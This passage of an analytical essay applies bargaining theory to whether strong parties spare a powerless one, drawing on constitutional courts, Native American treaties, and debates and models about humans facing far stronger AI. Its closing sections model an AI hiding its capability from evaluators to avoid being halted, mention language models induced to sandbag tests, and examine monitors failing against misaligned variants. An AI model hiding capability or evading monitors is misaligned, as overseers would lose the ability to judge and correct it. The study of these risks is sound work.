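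How much A would leave H depends heavily on how much A fears losing. Economists measure this fear with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who values money in proportion to its amount and 0.5 for the square-root measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. Suppose the loser always keeps 1 out of 100, and A has a 99% chance of winning. A would leave H up to 2.8 in exchange for certainty if its index were 0.5, and up to 13 if its index were 1.4. Someone with an index of 1.4 would refuse almost any gamble that might leave them with nothing, so the small gifts in the earlier table are forecasts only for parties that fear weakness less.

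### Courts as insurance

Politicians regularly face this kind of uncertainty, since a party that writes a constitution may lose the next election. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, used this to explain why politicians create courts that can strike down their own laws. A court restrains them while they govern and protects them when somebody else does. In his model, they will accept the court if

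chance of losing power × cost of losing power > cost of being restrained by the court.

If a party has a 30% chance of losing power and would lose 50 as a result, it will accept a court that leaves it up to 15 worse off. A party that expects to govern forever will not accept a court that leaves it any worse off, and Ginsburg says that autocrats have no need for judicial review.

Ginsburg adds that his theory does not require politicians to dislike risk. In the repeated game, risk-neutral parties never shared, because the strong party lost whatever the weak party gained. But they can have reason for restraint when harming an opponent hurts the opponent more than it benefits the winner. Jailing a rival, for example, may be a small convenience to a government and a disaster for the rival. If A has a 1% chance of being weak in any period and a discount factor of 0.99, it would agree to spare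 H any harm that benefits A less than about a hundredth as much as the same harm would hurt A. Even a small chance of changing places can therefore protect H from harm that barely benefits A, but it does little to stop A from taking what it really wants.

The insurance in a constitution can change with the electoral prospects of those in power, as it did in France. Charles de Gaulle was confident of winning elections when he had a new constitution drafted in 1958. It created a Constitutional Council that could review laws only before they took effect, and only at the request of a few office holders. In 1974, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small and depended on a coalition, gave minority groups in parliament the right to request reviews. Ginsburg reads the change as a guarantee for when Giscard's party would be out of power. Opposition groups have used the right frequently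 since.

Parties that win power may also try to delay the safeguards they agreed to earlier. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while they were helping to write the constitution of 1948 and were unsure of their future. They then won the first election under it, and the court did not begin work until 1956. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court but came to support it once they were in opposition.

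Ginsburg also compared court design with the strength of the largest legislative party in eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe. Powerful, independent courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics, as his theory predicted. A rival theory, that dominant parties create strong courts to reassure smaller ones, predicts the opposite. Eighteen countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

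In a much larger later study, *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), Ginsburg and Versteeg examined 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms do. The link with electoral politics does not by itself show what politicians were thinking.

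Stephenson (2003), *When the Devil Turns …*, explains courts as a way for rival parties that dislike risk to restrain each other. His explanation depends on continuing competition, so a court that both parties respect today may lose its protection once one of them expects always to win.

A court that parties accept for their own sake can also help people who will never hold office. In Germany, ordinary citizens can bring complaints to the Constitutional Court, so someone in H's position can use it. When French politicians extended the right to refer laws for review in 1974, they gave it to members of parliament but not to citizens. H's protection therefore depends on whether the strong parties let outsiders make claims. They may do so because outsiders' claims also help the court catch violations by their opponents.

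### When the strong are unsure about H

In the limiting case, A knows that H can't hurt it. If A is less certain, it may be more careful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that H could and would inflict a loss of 100. If A values money in proportion to the amount, it will give up at most 1 to remove that risk. If A has 100 and its satisfaction is the square root of its money, it will give up at most 1.99. In either case, A would give up at most about half as much to halve the risk.

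The protection lasts only as long as A cannot cheaply find out whether H is dangerous. Suppose H has a garden worth 0.8 to A. Taking it would expose A to an expected loss of 1, so A leaves it alone. If A could hire a spy for 0.1 to find out whether H is dangerous, it would. In 99 cases out of 100, the spy would report that H is harmless, and A would take the garden. H therefore gains by keeping its weakness secret, just as Fearon's states gain by exaggerating their strength. A could also learn by taking a single apple from the garden and seeing what happens.

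Uncertainty about H's future strength can be much worse for H than uncertainty about its present strength, because A may be able to stop H from ever becoming strong. In the earlier example, H controls the 100 in 1% of periods. If A had no arrangement with H and could end this permanently with a single payment, it would be willing to spend nearly all of one period's 100. Spending all of it would lose A 10 units of satisfaction once, while the gain of 0.1 in every later period is worth 9.9 in total at a discount factor of 0.99.

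A deal can remove most of A's motive to attack H. H would hand over the whole 100 in its strong periods in return for as little as about 0.04 in all the others. A would then have almost 100 in every period and would spend no more than about 4 to suppress H.

This works because H will soon be weak again and need A's help. If H instead had a 1% chance each period of becoming permanently strong, nothing would hold it to the deal once it did. A's future would be worth about 500 instead of 1,000, since A could expect to lose everything within about 100 periods. A would have a strong reason to suppress H while it still could. So although the chance of temporary strength gives H something to offer, the chance of permanent strength may put it in more danger than having no prospects at all.

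### Stronger parties that nobody has seen

H could also benefit from A's uncertainty about someone else. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the suitors who have taken over Odysseus's house mistreat a beggar. When one of them, Antinous, throws a stool at him, another warns that gods sometimes travel in disguise to see how people behave. The warning is about an observer stronger than all the suitors, who might judge them by how they treat someone with no power. (The beggar is Odysseus himself, who later kills Antinous, so they were also wrong about the beggar's strength.)

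Suppose A controls the whole 100 but thinks there may be an unseen party, C, that is much stronger. If C exists, it will take everything from A unless A has left something for H. With the square-root measure, A's choice depends on how much it has to leave:

| What A has to leave for H | Smallest chance of meeting C that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% |

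A tiny chance can therefore justify a tiny share, and if A is enormously wealthy, a tiny share might be enough for H to live on.

But A has to know what C wants. C might reward kindness to the weak, but it could equally despise waste and punish A for leaving H anything, or care only about whether A left some forest standing. If A thinks a C that punishes generosity is as likely as one that punishes cruelty, and the penalties are the same, the two possibilities cancel out and A has no reason to leave H anything. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God because of what a believer stands to gain, since it doesn't establish which god to believe in.

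A might guess what C wants from C's own position, since C can't be sure that it is the strongest either. If C fears a still stronger party, D, that judges the strong by how they treat the weak, C may want to be known for judging others the same way. But A would then have to guess what D wants, and adding more parties does not solve that problem. A would need some independent reason to think that powerful parties tend to favour protecting the weak. If it had one, it could leave H a small share as a precaution, and H would not need to know that C might exist.

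## Whether rivals would uphold the claims of a party that cannot repay

A and B gain no insurance by protecting H, because H can never return their help. But B might still stop A from robbing H if the robbery put something of B's at risk.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines a future in which AI systems do all the useful work and humans live on income from what they own. Assadi argues that if the AIs also owned property, they would leave human property alone even when they could easily take it. An AI that saw others expropriate humans would wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that felt safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less if they might lose what they earned. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property in *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on AIs wanting human labour, but the humans in Assadi's scenario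 have no labour that AIs want, which puts them close to H's position.

Assadi compares them with Alaskans, who own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He thinks this doesn't happen partly because of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

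His example of what follows such a loss of trust is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state seized industry and took grain from peasants. In an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so not all of the fall was due to the policy. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. H produces nothing, so taking from H could reduce output only by frightening A or B.

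Filan made much the same objection. Alaskans would resist, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. But AIs could choose to take only from those who don't do useful work, so an AI with a job would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that newer AIs will probably make today's working AIs obsolete, and that they will then be living on their savings, just as humans are. In the running example, suppose a newer party, C, will one day make B useless. If B lets A rob H for being useless, it helps to establish a rule that will later apply to B. If B instead upholds H's claims, H will never repay it, but C might later do the same for B. This would work like a pension scheme, in which workers support the retired and rely on the next generation to support them.

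How much B gains by refusing to help A rob H depends on B's own savings. If B has savings of 50 and would get 5 for helping, it should refuse only if helping would raise its chance of losing those savings by more than 10 percentage points. If A will rob H anyway, and C will draw the same lesson whether or not B takes part, then B gives up 5 by refusing without making its savings any safer.

The scheme also works only if newer generations keep arriving. If C knows that nothing will ever make it obsolete, it doesn't need the rule and can take B's savings once B is useless. B can foresee this, so it gains nothing by protecting H now. Filan raised the possibility that AI progress will eventually stop. Assadi thought that even then, changing fashions and social arrangements might keep making some AIs redundant.

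He also suggested that a C with nothing to fear might still hold back because it needs other workers. If C takes 10 from H once and its frightened workers demand higher wages in every later period, a rise of about 1.1 per period would cancel the gain at a discount factor of 0.9. Filan pointed out that C might prefer to get rid of the workers and run copies of itself on their computers. Assadi answered that the workers could threaten to destroy the computers, and that an economy would probably always need small, cheap AIs for simple work. In either case, H's safety depends on the workers' power to refuse, and lasts only while they think C could do the same to them.

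### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, reply to arguments like Assadi's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* on the book's companion website. They point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn, and his neighbours don't start locking their doors. They argue that AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

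Whether robbing H alarms B depends on what B thinks it reveals about A. Suppose B believes there is a 5% chance that A would rob B if it could, and that any party willing to rob B would also rob H. How much a robbery of H changes B's mind depends on how many parties that would never rob B would still rob H:

| Parties that would never rob B but would rob H | Chance that A would rob B, once A has robbed H |
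|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 34% |
| Half | 10% |
| Four in five | 6% |
| All | 5% |

The farmer's neighbours are in the last row, because everyone takes eggs from hens. Assadi's AIs are near the top. Either situation can sustain itself. If parties that want to be trusted leave H alone, robbing H is strong evidence of bad character, so they have a reason to keep leaving it alone. But another robbery is no evidence of bad character if everyone already robs H, so concern for reputation gives no one a reason to stop.

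Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may not have to judge one another by behaviour, because they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or build a new AI together that represents them both. Humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from a dishonest one. Assadi doubts that these methods would work so well, since neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them, and one party might hide a back door in a jointly built AI. If AIs still have to predict each other from past conduct, an AI's robbery of H remains evidence of how it might treat the others.

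They also doubt that there will be several AIs of similar strength. One might get far ahead of the rest, or several might merge. Assadi agrees that his argument fails if a single AI can do everything by itself. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI ability at 5% to 10%.

### Secure property for some

Slavery in the United States shows that strong property rights can leave some people out. Slaveholders trusted the courts to enforce contracts and protect their land, and the same courts treated enslaved people as property. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, officials in free states had to help return people who had escaped. Parties with no stake in a particular plantation thus enforced its owner's claims, but not those of the people enslaved there.

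The conquest of Native American land is an even more direct test of Assadi's argument, since it was a large expropriation by people whose own prosperity depended on secure property. American settlers did not stop building farms for fear that the government would take their land too. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed a group of Tlingit people in Alaska nothing for timber on land they had long occupied, because Congress had never recognised their title. The ruling does not seem to have made other Alaskans fear that the government would take their houses.

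The line between insiders and outsiders can move, however. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of whom belonged to his congregation. American slavery also threatened some free people. Under the 1850 law, people accused of having escaped could not testify or have a jury trial, so free Black people in the North risked being taken by mistake or by fraud. Several northern states passed laws to protect them.

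These cases suggest that people who might be mistaken for the victims have reason to fear being next. People who were unlikely to be mistaken for them had much less to fear, and many of them profited.

### Rules that punish bystanders

B could also have a reason to protect H if others would punish B for failing to. Suppose A, B and C trade with one another in every period. Each pair's trade is worth 10 to each side, so each party earns 20 per period. H's garden yields a crop worth 10 per period, which any of the three could take. They follow the rule that nobody trades for one period with a party that robbed H or broke this boycott.

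At a discount factor of 0.9, losing a period's trade is worth 18 at the time of the offence:

- If A takes the crop, it gains 10 and loses 18.
- If B trades with A during the boycott, it gains 10 and loses 18 when the others boycott B.
- If C then trades with B, it too gains 10 and loses 18.

The rule protects H even if nobody cares about H and H can never do anything in return. It works only while the crop is worth less than 18. Above that, even a permanent boycott would not stop A from taking the crop in every period and living without trade.

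A rule that protected only A, B and C would be just as stable. If B alone boycotted A for robbing H, B would lose 10 and nobody would join in. Under the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. The others can hold H down to zero, so H could get a generous share or next to nothing.

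Under the rule that leaves H out, the three strong parties would split the crop, and each would have 23.3 per period instead of 20. No single party can bring this about by breaking the old rule, but all three can agree to change it. Fear that they would be left out next might still stop them, because the change could make them doubt their promises to each other. If those doubts ended all trade, each would lose everything it earns, so the change benefits them only if the chance of this is below one in seven. If the crop were worth 1 instead of 10, the chance would have to be below about 1.6%.

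A small claim is therefore safer than a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property, and predict that the humans there would soon hold nearly all the power. The prediction is much less convincing if the mice own only a single barn. If humans held a fixed sum while the AI economy grew, the sum might soon be too small to be worth seizing. If they owned a fixed fraction of the economy, as shareholders do, the temptation to seize it would grow as the economy did.

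People have enforced rules of this kind without a government. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the mining camps of the California gold rush, where miners wrote contracts that set out who could dig where. The other miners defended a miner's claim as long as he kept to the contract, but anyone could take it if he broke the contract.

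The contracts did not cover the people who already lived in California. In 1851 and 1852, more than a hundred Native nations signed eighteen treaties with the United States, agreeing to give up about 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator John Weller of California said that the reservations contained gold and that the whole army could not have kept miners off them.

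Other rules have protected people who produce less. Assadi reports the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's finding that hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their kill, through ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. But the people who receive the meat help enforce the rule, and a hunter who is unlucky this week may have meat to share next week. H can neither help enforce such a rule nor repay others later.

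### What would tip the balance

Stronger parties might keep a rule that protects H if they could not easily separate H's claims from their own. Suppose H owns 10 units of an investment fund and B owns 90. If A and B took H's share and split it equally, B would gain 5. But if the resulting errors and lawsuits cost B 5% of its own holding, it would lose 4.5, leaving a net gain of only 0.5.

Alaska Natives benefited from a similar situation sixteen years after the Tlingit lost their case. Oil companies had found a huge field in northern Alaska in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline, but Native claims to the land were unsettled. The companies needed clear title, so they wanted a settlement. In 1971 Congress settled the claims for 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion.

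Strong parties can also separate a weak party's claims from other claims in advance, if they expect to gain enough. A lender with a mortgage on H's garden will defend the garden against thieves, but may take it if H misses a payment. A share register that lists which owners are human makes it easier to expropriate only humans.

An uncertain boundary between humans and AIs helps H for a similar reason. Filan told Assadi that he would count a digital copy of a human mind as human. If AIs disagreed about such cases, or if many of them had human partners, a rule against human property might affect them too. Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely when a powerful and clearly separate AI society meets human society suddenly. If many kinds of AI develop gradually inside mixed organisations, he expects something more like today's economy, where a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon.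 But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them, whereas no such state governs A and B.

Whether the rule holds also depends on how much each enforcer loses by enforcing it. B gives up 10 whenever it boycotts A. If B earned most of its income from A, C would have to make a much larger threat to get B to take part. A rule with many small enforcers may hold better, as long as they can find out who has robbed H.

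The ability to leave can sometimes protect a party that has no enforcers. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), rival AIs take less from the humans under their control because those humans can leave for a different AI, which would reduce the first AI's future income. This protects people who produce something worth stealing, but it would not protect H, because no one would lose income if H left.

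### Promises made while H was still strong

Humans now own nearly everything and write the laws, so they might use their present strength to obtain promises about the future. The difficulty is that those who make the promises may be unable to commit to keeping them. Fearon identified this problem as one of the main rational explanations for war, because states may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

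Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several seemingly different kinds of war, including preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over territory that would make its owner stronger. To avoid a fight, the party that is about to become strong has to promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting now, but once it is strong, it will want to break that promise.

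Suppose A and H share 100 in every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, all periods together are worth 1,000 today. Fighting would destroy a tenth of this and give the winner the rest. H has an 80% chance of winning today but no chance from the next period on, so fighting now is worth 720 to H and 180 to A. Both would be better off if H received 75 in every period, which is worth 750 to H and leaves 250 for A. But from the next period on, A could stop giving H its 75, because H could no longer win a fight. A can credibly offer H at most today's 100, which is less than the 720 H expects from fighting, so H fights.

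If H's chance of winning fell by only 3 percentage points per period, A could always buy peace:

| H's chance of winning | What A has to pay H in that period |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 |
| 20% | 42.3 |
| 0 | 0 |

Each payment is just enough to make H willing to wait another period, so H never has a reason to fight, and after 27 periods it has nothing. Saving the payments would not help, because A could take the savings. A slow decline is therefore more peaceful than a sudden one, but H ends up with nothing either way.

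Powell applies the same reasoning to Fearon's idea of drawing lots for things that can't be divided. He agrees that such a bargain would be better for both sides than a fight, but says the problem is getting the loser to accept the result. If A and H drew lots for a house and H won, A could still take the house.

A little remaining strength can also put a weak party in danger. Powell notes that a state may attack because deterring an opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. If guarding against H costs A 2 in each period, or 20 over the whole future, A would rather spend 15 on removing H. In the interview, Assadi mentioned that losing insurgents can still do a lot of damage. This gives the strong a reason not to provoke them, but also a reason to eliminate them.

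An outside party could hold A to its promise, but would need its own reason to do so. In 1839 Britain and four other European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. Britain also feared a German victory over France and German control of the coast facing England, so it had reason to defend Belgium even without the guarantee.

### Treaties and battles

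The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native nations while it was growing stronger relative to them. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why land disputes sometimes ended in treaties and sometimes in battles. Both sides lose by fighting, so in their model the choice depends on how much each would lose by fighting compared with negotiating. According to an account of the article in The American Conservative, for example, better weapons on one side make violence more likely, and clear, widely recognised land rights make a bargain easier to reach.

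To test this, Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles over time. According to International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, tribes at first often gave up their claims when settlers arrived, and usually negotiated when they did press one. Treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises the later pattern:

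| Period | Treaties and battles |
|---|---|
| 1790 to 1840 | Far more treaties than battles in every decade |
| Next three decades | More battles than treaties |
| After the Civil War | Battles increased sharply and treaties ceased |

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, which the country established during the Mexican War of the 1840s and enlarged during the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Once taxpayers paid for the army, settlers could lobby the federal government to take land for them. Professional soldiers also stood to gain from war, since battles brought promotion.

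This explanation fits the timing, but other things changed in the same decades. The country's population outside the Native nations grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870. Railways crossed the Plains, and the frontier reached nations that lived by hunting over wide areas and whose land was harder to buy. Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. Comparing national totals cannot separate the army's effect from the effects of these other changes.

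It also treats a treaty as the peaceful alternative to force, so a nation that signed after settlers had burned its crops would still count as a peaceful case. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) presents another formal model of the conflict, which covers the violence and coercion that came before negotiations. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the effect of force on treaty terms and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for land. Bargaining theory predicts this when one side's chance of winning a war improves, even if no war takes place.

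In 1851, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, or about six cents an acre. The government's minimum price for public land was then $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. In 1862, after a crop failure, the Santee went to war and lost within weeks.

Rival powers did little to make the United States keep its promises. Britain fought beside several Native nations in the War of 1812, and in the peace talks it at first demanded a separate territory for them. It settled for an article in the treaty of 1814 that required the United States to restore the land and rights the nations had held in 1811. The United States largely ignored the article, and Britain did not go back to war over it.

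The Cherokee had treaties with the federal government, had taken up the settled farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, and had powerful allies. The Indian Removal Act of 1830, which authorised the government to exchange land in the West for theirs, passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. President Andrew Jackson's government kept pressing for removal, and in 1838 the army marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

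Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He also thinks removal was a mistake even by selfish standards, because it gave other Native nations less reason to trust American offers and so made the later wars worse. If he is right, the broken promise hurt the United States, but the harm came from other weak parties that could still fight, and it came too late to help the Cherokee.

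## Models in which humans bargain with far stronger AI

By the 1830s the Cherokee faced a U.S. government that no longer needed their agreement. Several recent papers put humanity in a similar position, facing AI systems that depend on people at first but may later stop needing them.

Mohseni's preprint, which has the most detailed model, tests the hope that humans and AI will always need each other and so will always treat each other well. The economics writer Noah Smith, for example, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni compares what humans would get from a peaceful agreement with what they had before AI.

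### What human cooperation is worth to the AI

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Six quantities determine the result:

- Capability is how much of its goal the AI can produce with all the resources.
- Independence is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human cooperation. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 humans add nothing.
- The AI's cost of conflict is the fraction of its output that humans could destroy if talks failed.
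- The human cost of conflict is the fraction of their pre-AI well-being that humans would lose if talks failed.
- Bargaining power covers other advantages, such as patience and speed.
- Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human well-being. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.

In one model, humans and AI reach a version of Nash's bargaining solution that favours the side with more bargaining power. Human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the fraction of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans held everything and s was 1, so their well-being was about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans reach the same well-being with a tenth of the resources.

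Suppose the AI gives no weight to human well-being and could produce 70% of its full output alone. Human cooperation is worth the other 30%, so the AI would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep it. Humans need only 10%, so a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be apart. If the AI could produce 95% alone, it would give up at most 5%, and no deal could bring humans back to their old level. Exchange alone can leave humans better off than before AI only if

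independence < 1 − the share humans need.

Humans also need some minimum share to keep working and to maintain their institutions. If that minimum is larger than the share that restores their old well-being, the condition uses the minimum instead.

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because a tenfold increase in capability makes both human help and the resources the AI hands over worth ten times as much to it. The condition depends instead on how much of the work still needs people. This limit resembles the one in the core, where no player gets more than it adds to the coalition.

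Humans can also have leverage by threatening damage. If they could destroy 8% of the AI's output, an AI with 95% independence would give up as much as 13% of the resources to avoid a breakdown. Mohseni does not count this as mutual benefit, because giving up that much would leave the AI worse off than if there were no humans. The threat weakens as the AI improves, unless the damage humans can do grows as fast. If humans need a tenth of the resources and can destroy only 20 units of output, they can no longer rely on this threat to get what they need once a fully independent AI's capability passes 200.

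Humans may not get a deal that benefits them even when one is possible. Suppose the AI cannot produce anything without people but has nearly all the bargaining power, and 5% of the resources is enough to keep people working. If humans would lose half their pre-AI well-being when talks failed, the AI has to give them only the 5%. Their well-being is then 0.39, about three fifths of its pre-AI level.

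Mohseni computed the outcome for 16,384 parameter combinations. A deal better for both sides existed in 62% of them, but an AI with no concern for humans reached one in only 37%. Bargaining power explains the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Mohseni also follows one path along which the AI's independence, capability and bargaining power rise together with the harm that conflict would do to humans. Humans on this path need a third of the resources to stay at their old level, so a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI can do two thirds of the work alone. But humans fall below that level once the AI can do about one third of it.

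### Many AIs and many groups of humans

Competition between AIs could increase what humans receive for cooperating. If several AIs bid to partner with humans, and humans can work with only one, humans receive the full value that their cooperation adds. But if an AI can get 95% of the resources without humans, that value is only 5% of the resources. The winning AI also gains nothing over working alone, and copies of one model might not bid against each other.

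Competition between humans has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI cannot run without a certain component, and several identical groups of people can each supply it. Unless they sell jointly, they will undercut each other like the right-glove holders in Shapley's market, until the chosen supplier gets only what it would have had without a deal.

A small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere is much better placed. In an example with an AI of capability 100, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This group stays above its old level until independence reaches about 92%, even if the AI gives human well-being no weight. For the rest of the population to do the same, the AI would have to give human well-being a weight of 0.81 at 50% independence and 0.96 at 90%. The gap arises because the example also assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more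 to lose from conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority would not need the AI to give human well-being any weight at 50% independence.

Mohseni applies the example to proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control would preserve some human leverage, but only for whoever controlled the hardware, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

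### How much an independent AI would have to care

When the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, humans are in H's position. An AI that cares only about its own goal loses output with every unit of resources it leaves humans, so they can return to their old level only if the AI gives some weight to their well-being.

In the case where resources are ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them. An AI of capability 100 gives up 10 units of its own output by leaving them that tenth, and human well-being rises from 0 to 0.632. If the AI's weight on human well-being is α, it gains from this only if

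α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × 10,

which means α must be above about 0.94. At capability 1,000 the AI gives up 100 units for the same human gain, and α must be above about 0.994. This minimum applies under any bargaining rule, because it requires only that both sides end up better off than they would be without each other.

An AI with all the bargaining power needs a little more concern. It decides unit by unit, and the last unit that humans need does them less good than the first. The table gives both figures for humans who need a tenth of the resources:

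| Capability | Output the AI gives up | Least weight under any bargaining rule | Least weight if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Mohseni warns that any single weight depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If human well-being before AI were measured as 6.32 instead of 0.632, the minimum weight at capability 100 would be 0.61 instead of 0.94. It would still rise towards 1 as capability grew, reaching 0.94 at capability 1,000.

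The climb depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it compared with the good that unit would do for humans at their old level. The premise has some support, because more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. For example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal. But the premise also requires the value of the resources to keep growing with capability, which Mohseni assumes.

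If the AI's goal has a limit, the required weight stops rising. Mohseni repeated the 16,384 computations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, and none of them required a weight of 0.9 or more. When independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the typical required weight was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for an insatiable goal.

Human needs might also shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. If resources in human hands became 100 times as productive when capability reached 100, and 1,000 times as productive when it reached 1,000, leaving humans enough would always take 1 unit of the AI's output. The required weight would stay at 0.61, or 0.73 if the AI had all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts this reasoning but doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy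 people need.

An AI may also care about something that only resembles human well-being. Suppose training taught it to value people's reported satisfaction, and only half of that measure changes with how well people actually live. A weight of 0.95 on reported satisfaction then has the same effect as a weight of about 0.90 on well-being, which is too low at capability 100.

People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as to live comfortably. Suppose they weight consumption and control equally, no gain in consumption would make up for losing all control, and the AI has all the bargaining power. If full control lets them correct the AI half the time, an AI that could otherwise reach its goal completely will accept correction only if it gives them a weight of at least 0.5. If full control lets them correct it every time, the weight must be at least 0.67. Better oversight therefore requires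 the AI to care more about people, because it interferes more with what the AI wants. This result does not depend on insatiable goals.

Mohseni accepts that an AI's lack of dependence on humans would not by itself make them worse off, since they would keep what they had if the AI left them alone. But they could become worse off without any violence if the AI outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

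### Stopping before the balance changes

Humans are not in H's position yet, and they might stop AI development before they are. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, humans reach an agreement with the AI. They then either halt development, which preserves the agreement, or let the AI become more capable and bargain again. As in Powell's account of war, the party gaining strength cannot be trusted to keep today's terms.

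In Mohseni's example, the AI has a capability of 2 in the first period and 100 in the second. The computation covers a grid of possible values for its later independence and bargaining power, and finds how often humans halt even though going on could have been better for both sides:

| Weight the AI gives to human well-being | Share of cases in which humans halt to both sides' loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
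| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

An AI's moderate concern for humans makes things worse because it gives humans more to protect. An AI with a weight of 0.8 leaves humans all the resources in the first period, when it has little use for them. To match that later, humans would need 30% of the resources, rather than the 10% that restores their pre-AI level. Once the AI's capability is 100, its concern is too weak for it to give them 30%, so humans stop.

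If the AI could bind itself to giving humans a share later, humans would never halt development when doing so would leave both sides worse off. But the AI might later outwit whoever enforced that commitment. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up such commitments while humans can still halt development.

Humans also have to know when to halt an AI, and the threat of being halted gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and continuing is worth 10 to the AI. If evaluators detect the deception 60% of the time, hiding gains the AI 4 on average, so it hides if the drawbacks of hiding add up to less than 4.

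In this model, even an AI that cares about humans hides its capability, because it also wants to keep operating. Tests then reveal little about which systems are capable, and an AI that people catch hiding is no more likely to be misaligned than any other capable AI. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common, because otherwise humans would not trust an AI that appeared weak. Researchers have induced language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on its capability alone.

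### Whether concern would last

Even an AI that cares enough about humans to leave them resources may lose ground to AIs that don't. Mohseni assumes that variants of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to humans and misaligned variants leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of what they have, misaligned variants lose 15% on average, more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so they die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, misaligned variants lose 7.5% on average and eventually replace the aligned ones.

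If the monitors are AIs from the same population, misalignment can spread among them too. Suppose they would catch half of the misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned, and proportionally fewer as misaligned variants become more common. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

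When several AIs care about humans, helping humans is a public good among them. An AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The generous AIs also grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the humans' share eventually falls to or below the level that matches their life before AI, even if another AI cares a great deal.

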